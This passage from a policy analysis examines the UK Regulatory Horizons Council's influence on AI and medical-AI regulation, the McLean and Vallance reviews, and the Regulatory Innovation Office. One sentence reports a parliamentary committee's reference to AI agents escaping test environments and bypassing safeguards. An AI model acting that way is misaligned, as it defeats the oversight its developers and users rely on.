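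The Council features more in the review's final report, from November 2023. In the cross-cutting part of the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, McLean (2023) recommended that the government respond to the Council's advice within three months and set out how it would carry out whatever it accepted. She also wanted the Council to respond faster to new priorities, draw on more expertise from industry and align its work closely with the government's plans for science. That alignment could have limited the Council's independence. HM Government replied that the Council should continue to choose its own subjects, "with regard for" those plans.

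McLean focused mainly on why regulators are cautious. They told her they expect blame if a new product does harm but little credit if it succeeds. They also have many duties to balance, and in energy the number of legal duties had risen from 8 to 21. Most regulators already had a legal duty to consider economic growth, but nobody systematically checked whether they did, and few people outside the regulators knew about the duty. McLean recommended clearer guidance on the growth duty and public reporting by regulators. She also wanted ministers to state in advance how much risk they would accept in each sector, which would give regulators "political cover" to support new products.

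The government accepted eleven of her twelve recommendations. It wanted more evidence on the remaining one, a trial in which regulators could ask ministers how to balance competing risks. Labour has since taken up the same theme. Its Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen the growth duty for certain regulators and let ministers give them "strategic steers", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

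A stronger duty might not achieve much. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) thinks the duty is unlikely to change regulators' decisions unless other things change too. Carr gives the bill a reasonably good chance of helping regulation adapt faster, provided that successful trials can quickly lead to permanent changes. But Carr also expects the bill to make the system more complex, and sees complexity as the main reason regulation is costly and slows growth. McLean's findings partly support this scepticism. If regulators fear blame for a disaster more than they value credit for growth, a reporting requirement will do little to change that.

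### Did the review put growth before protection?

There are good grounds for thinking that the review favoured industry. Hunt had asked for ways to attract investment and help British companies grow, and both of Vallance's advisers on digital technology came from the industry. His warning against early regulation rests on what companies told him, and they have an interest in lighter rules. Vallance suggested that ministers consider targets for innovation in the sandbox, but none for preventing harm. He also proposed to protect companies in the sandbox from liability without explaining how a customer injured in a trial would get compensation.

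A defender could reply that the review's purpose was speed and that other parts of government were responsible for safety. Vallance also wrote that regulators "rightly safeguard against the risks of AI", and he wanted the sandbox to take account of ethics, privacy and consumer protection. McLean insisted that regulators should support growth without compromising public safety. A supervised trial may also protect people better than an ordinary launch, because the regulator can see problems early and stop the test. Delay can itself do harm if it keeps a useful medical tool from patients.

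The reply is fair on sandboxes, if the regulator has the staff to supervise them and can refuse a risky trial. It is weaker on timing. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than Britain's ability to manage the risks. The MPs pointed to recent cases in which AI agents had escaped test environments and bypassed safeguards, and argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. If they are right, regulating too late can also hold back growth, and the review gave little weight to that possibility.

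Copyright is harder to defend in this way, because there the two sides' interests directly conflict. Free use of books, music and pictures saves AI companies money that they might otherwise pay to the creators. Vallance hoped that the two industries would "continue to grow in partnership", but he did not say how they should share the gains, and the negotiators then failed to agree on this.

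## How much did the Council influence UK policy on AI, and what limited it?

The Council probably had little influence on the UK's general approach to AI. The government cited it once in the white paper, to support ideas that others had already proposed. It played a larger part in policy on medical AI, where the government accepted most of its advice, although much of that advice backed work that officials had already begun. The Council's weak powers, small staff and slow replies from government partly explain its limited influence. It also chose to work on other subjects while ministers were settling their AI policy.

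### One citation in the white paper

*Closing the gap* came out in June 2022, nine months after the National AI Strategy, so it cannot have shaped the strategy. The 2022 policy paper followed a month later. Officials may have seen a draft of the report before then, because the Council's minutes for March 2022 mention plans to test the recommendations on the Treasury, the business department and the Brexit Opportunities Unit. But the government had been preparing its AI policy since the previous autumn, so a draft that late is unlikely to have changed the policy's direction.

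The white paper is a better test, since by then the government had had nine months to consider the report. The government mentioned the Council in one sentence and its footnote, describing a principles-based approach as "in line with" four earlier works, one of them by the Council. The others were the government's own Plan for Digital Regulation, a 2021 report by a taskforce of Conservative MPs on regulatory reform, and the Vallance review. This wording means that the approach agrees with those works, but it doesn't show that the government took anything from them.

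Elsewhere in the white paper, the government credited Vallance with the idea of the sandbox and thanked the AI Council, a separate committee of experts, for three years of advice on the National AI Strategy and on governing AI. When it listed the six characteristics it wanted its framework to have, it named the same works as before but left out the Regulatory Horizons Council. Officials can pick up an idea without citing it, but nothing in the footnotes suggests that the Council was an important source.

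### Similar ideas, older sources

The six characteristics resemble the Council's six focal points, but they also resemble the taskforce's description of good regulation, which the government quoted in the white paper.

| Characteristic in the white paper | Closest focal point in *Closing the gap* | Closest term used by the 2021 taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-innovation | The aim of all six | Experimental |
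| Proportionate | Proportionate approach to risks and benefits | Proportionate |
| Trustworthy | Ethics and public engagement | None |
| Adaptable | Timing; alternative forms of regulation | Responsive; forward-looking |
| Clear | Commercial considerations, in part, since investors want to know the rules | None |
| Collaborative | Culture of openness | Collaborative |

The Council's list is slightly closer to the government's than the taskforce's is. But the taskforce reported a year earlier, and the Council had drawn its themes from existing sets of principles. The government could therefore easily have arrived at the same six words without reading *Closing the gap*.

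The people involved also overlapped. George Freeman, one of the taskforce's MPs, met the Council in March 2021, before the taskforce reported. He described a plan to replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", and members heard that the Council could later help to police the taskforce's recommendations. Freeman became science minister that September. It is hard to say who influenced whom, because the same people were exchanging the same ideas.

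The decision not to create an AI regulator is older still. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI, on which Matt Ridley sat, had advised against AI-specific regulation. Council members recalled this advice in April 2022, when their own study of medical AI was finding no gap that required a new regulator. Existing regulators were already dealing with AI in their own fields, and *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* describes the white paper's model as a "continuation of a sector-led approach".

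The strongest evidence for the Council's influence is the close match between its advice on AI expertise and a specific government proposal. The Council recommended that regulators share scarce AI specialists. Nine months later, the UK government reported that regulators often could not find suitable candidates, and suggested a common pool of experts. However, the evidence it cited for this proposal included a 2022 Alan Turing Institute study on regulators' capacity for AI, but not the Council's report.

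### Other priorities

In September 2022, two weeks before the government's call for views on the policy paper closed, the Council agreed to respond. Its later minutes do not record what it wrote. The government summarised the responses by theme without naming the senders, so nobody can trace the Council's advice to the white paper.

In February 2023, six weeks before the white paper, the Regulatory Horizons Council chose its work for the year. According to its minutes, members gave priority to hydrogen-powered ships, quantum technology and the follow-up to *Closing the gap*. They put AI, carbon markets and the metaverse on a list of subjects to monitor and discuss again in six months. In March they agreed that it usually works better to discuss regulating the applications of a technology than the technology itself. The government had given much the same reason for regulating the uses of AI,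 and for the Council it was also a reason not to study AI as a whole.

The Council discussed AI again in April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Members discussed whether to publish their own letter about the proposed pause, but were unsure whether it would be useful or just add to "the noise in an already crowded space", and put off the decision. They also left open whether the Council should comment on fast-moving events at all, since it normally worked through long projects. Later minutes do not mention a letter from the Council about the pause.

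In September 2023, around the time it was due to discuss AI again, the Council took on studies of space and engineering biology. That November, it was learning from AI regulation rather than shaping it. While preparing its report on quantum technology, members considered borrowing arrangements from other fields, including a joint advice service for AI in healthcare. Members did not suggest AI regulation as a future project until July 2024, and they wanted its scope to be narrow enough to be useful to businesses.

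The white paper depended on dozens of regulators acting without a legal duty, and the Council had surveyed regulators on this sort of problem. There was a case for staying out, because the Council picked subjects where it thought it could add something and the government already had the AI Council, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Vallance review to advise it on AI. But few of these advisers specialised in how regulators behave.

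### The report on medical AI

The Council published its only report on AI in November 2022. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and Council member, led the work. Members decided at the outset to separate real gaps in regulation from perceived ones, and to check which gaps regulators were already filling.

The Regulatory Horizons Council's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022) warned that there was very little evidence on how safe AI medical devices were outside pilot studies. An error in a tool for a national screening programme could harm people across the country and go unnoticed for months or years. Nobody yet knew the best way to detect and respond to such errors, and there was little agreement on how to make sure the devices were safe.

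The report singled out two technical risks, poor generalisability and bias. A system that generalises poorly performs well on its developers' data but worse in a new hospital, where the scanners or the patients may differ. Bias can arise when a group is missing from the training data or when the data reflect past prejudice. The system may then work less well for that group even when its average results look good, so the Council wanted "safety for all" and not just "safety on average".

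It made 15 recommendations, which follow a product from its design to its withdrawal.

- **Before approval:** manufacturers should have to show that they have tested for both risks and reduced them, and should explain how far a user can interpret the system's results.
- **Before use in a hospital:** the manufacturer and the hospital should gather evidence that the product works there. One method is a silent trial, in which the system analyses new patients' data but doctors do not use its results.
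- **During use:** the NHS, regulators and manufacturers should monitor performance actively, and each hospital should agree a "plan B" with the manufacturer in case it has to withdraw the product.
- **For the regulator:** the MHRA should have long-term funding for this work and should publish a register of every such product, with a summary in plain English of what it is for.

The Council also wanted a framework that was "legislatively light", built on existing rules for medical software and making the most of standards and guidance. Many of the people it consulted had asked for softer tools, which also need no time in Parliament. "Light" describes the form of the rules more than their strictness, since the Council still wanted the MHRA to demand evidence on bias.

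The Council proposed letting some products reach patients sooner, with more of the evidence gathered once they were in use. This could help patients who have no good alternative, but it is safe only if somebody watches the results closely. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the Council's recommendations about monitoring and funding.

### Ten accepted, five in principle

The government published its full response, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Merron, 2025), on 10 March 2025, more than two years after the report. Baroness Merron, a junior health minister, signed it. The government accepted ten of the 15 recommendations outright and the other five "in principle", but it substantially weakened some of those five.

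| Accepted in principle | What the government offered |
|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA | Continued support for "appropriate funding", and £1 million already given for a sandbox |
| Local evidence before use | Guidance on introducing products in stages and checking them on site |
| Systems for improving products in use | Support, though much of this lay outside the MHRA's remit |
| A "plan B" in contracts with hospitals | Guidance, because the MHRA thought the requirement belonged in NHS purchasing rules |
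| A public register with plain-English summaries | An existing database, with no plans to make companies publish what a device is for |

The Council's first recommendation was on funding, but the Council did not get the long-term commitment it wanted. Although the government accepted its advice on training regulators, the MHRA was to expand its skills "within existing resources".

The government fully accepted ten recommendations, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because Merron mostly answered by pointing to existing law or to the MHRA's own programme of reform for medical software and AI. That programme began before the report, and the Council had cited it and urged the government to support it. When the government accepted the call for light legislation, it noted that this fitted its general approach to AI, which it had developed separately.

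### Medical AI regulation since the report

The MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, opened in spring 2024. In the pilot, the MHRA used real products and prototypes to work through problems that the rules did not clearly settle, with help from the NHS and the organisations that certify devices. The white paper traces the "airlock" idea to the MHRA's own 2022 programme rather than to the Council.

The Innovative Devices Access Pathway is a closer match. The MHRA and its partners began this pilot in September 2023 to speed up products that address an unmet need in the NHS, ten months after the Council had recommended a pathway with that name. The recommendation may have helped win support for the scheme, although the Council's use of the name suggests that officials were already discussing it. Stronger legal duties on manufacturers to monitor their devices took effect in June 2025. They apply to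 all medical devices and came from a wider reform on which the MHRA had consulted in 2021.

In her response, Merron also asked officials to talk to the Council about carrying out a new review, on generative AI in healthcare, which had barely featured in the debate when the Council wrote its report. Six months later the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and chose Denniston to chair it. The Council's thinking on medical AI may have its greatest effect through this appointment. But Denniston was already a leading researcher in the field, and the MHRA might well have chosen him even if the Council had never existed.

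### Why fusion went better

The government accepted all of the Council's recommendations on fusion energy within about a year. Parliament put the central one into law in the Energy Act 2023, which keeps fusion plants under the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators and exempts them from the licences that nuclear power stations need.

That study had several advantages. It addressed a question that ministers already had to settle, which was who would regulate a prototype plant the government was planning. Members had noted in 2020 that only a small group of organisations was involved, and few of them objected to the report. With AI, ministers faced no single decision of this kind. Many departments and regulators were involved, and ministers had plenty of other advice.

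*Closing the gap* had the same problem. In November 2021 members predicted that a report with no single department behind it would need more lobbying. According to the Council's minutes, its staff were still talking to officials in September 2022 about how the government would publish a response. But Liz Truss had just become prime minister, and the staff had not yet met the new ministers. The neurotechnology study had a similar problem, because the Cabinet Office board that commissioned it no longer existed when the report was ready.

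The Council had no power to compel a regulator, but it could still persuade one. The ICO's 2023 report on neurotechnology built on the Council's work, and the ICO promised guidance on brain data by 2025. The subject was narrow and new, and one regulator could follow the advice without needing others to act.

### A small staff and thin evaluation

Requests for the Council's advice grew with its reputation, but its staff did not grow to match. In April 2022 members discussed passing some requests to other bodies. In June 2023 they turned down a full study of the uses of genetic data outside healthcare, partly because of their "limited resources". A large project on AI would have meant giving up other work.

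The Council also had few ways to tell whether its work made a difference. In 2023 its staff evaluated the projects on neurotechnology and medical AI by interviewing people who had contributed to them. Most were positive and thought the Council filled an important gap by concentrating on regulation. But they had reason to think well of a project they had helped with, and the government had not yet responded in full on medical AI. The interviews are therefore evidence that the Council consulted people well, but weak evidence of its effect on policy. A year later, members were still asking for better ways to track what happened after a report came out.

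Outside criticism has been mild. McLean's 2023 review asked both the Council and the government to act faster, and the government's slow response on medical AI supports her point about the government. By the time the response arrived, generative AI had changed the field enough for the minister to suggest a new review.

### Inside the Regulatory Innovation Office

Labour promised a Regulatory Innovation Office in its 2024 manifesto and opened it within DSIT that October. The office tries to speed up regulators' decisions on new technologies. It began with four areas the Council had worked on: engineering biology, space, AI and digital technology in healthcare, and connected and autonomous technology such as drones. A month before the launch, Council members had met Lord Vallance, by then science minister, and discussed helping the office choose its subjects. This is some of the better evidence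 that the Council influenced the government's priorities, although ministers had their own reasons to favour these industries.

The two bodies also shared staff. The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary, June 2025* (2025) lists Lord Willetts, a former science minister, as the office's chair and Jim Foudy as a deputy director. Foudy had attended the Regulatory Horizons Council's meetings as a senior official since 2020. The Council became part of the office in October 2025.

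Under a charter that the Regulatory Horizons Council (2026) published on 6 February, the government must now respond to every recommendation within three months, state whether it accepts or rejects each one, and give reasons when it disagrees. It must also set dates for carrying out what it accepts and make clear which of its commitments are new. Such a rule would have made the response on medical AI much easier to judge. The Regulatory Innovation Office is responsible for making sure that accepted recommendations lead to action, which was not clearly anyone's job before. However, the charter is not law and sets no penalty for departments that miss the deadline.

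In return, the Council lost some of its freedom. When it moved to DSIT in 2023, officials assured members that they could still set their own work programme, and the government repeated that promise later in the year. But under the charter, the government sets the programme annually. The government also aims to publish the Council's reports within three months of receiving them, but can delay publication if it gives reasons. In 2022, members had argued that a report should not have to wait until a department was ready for it.

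This arrangement could give the Council more influence over AI in fields where ministers want advice, such as healthcare. It also makes the Council less likely to examine questions ministers would rather avoid, such as whether regulators need a legal duty to apply the AI principles. The Council made little use of its earlier freedom on AI, so the immediate loss may be small. The Council may still propose work outside the agreed programme, but would depend on the office's staff to carry it out.
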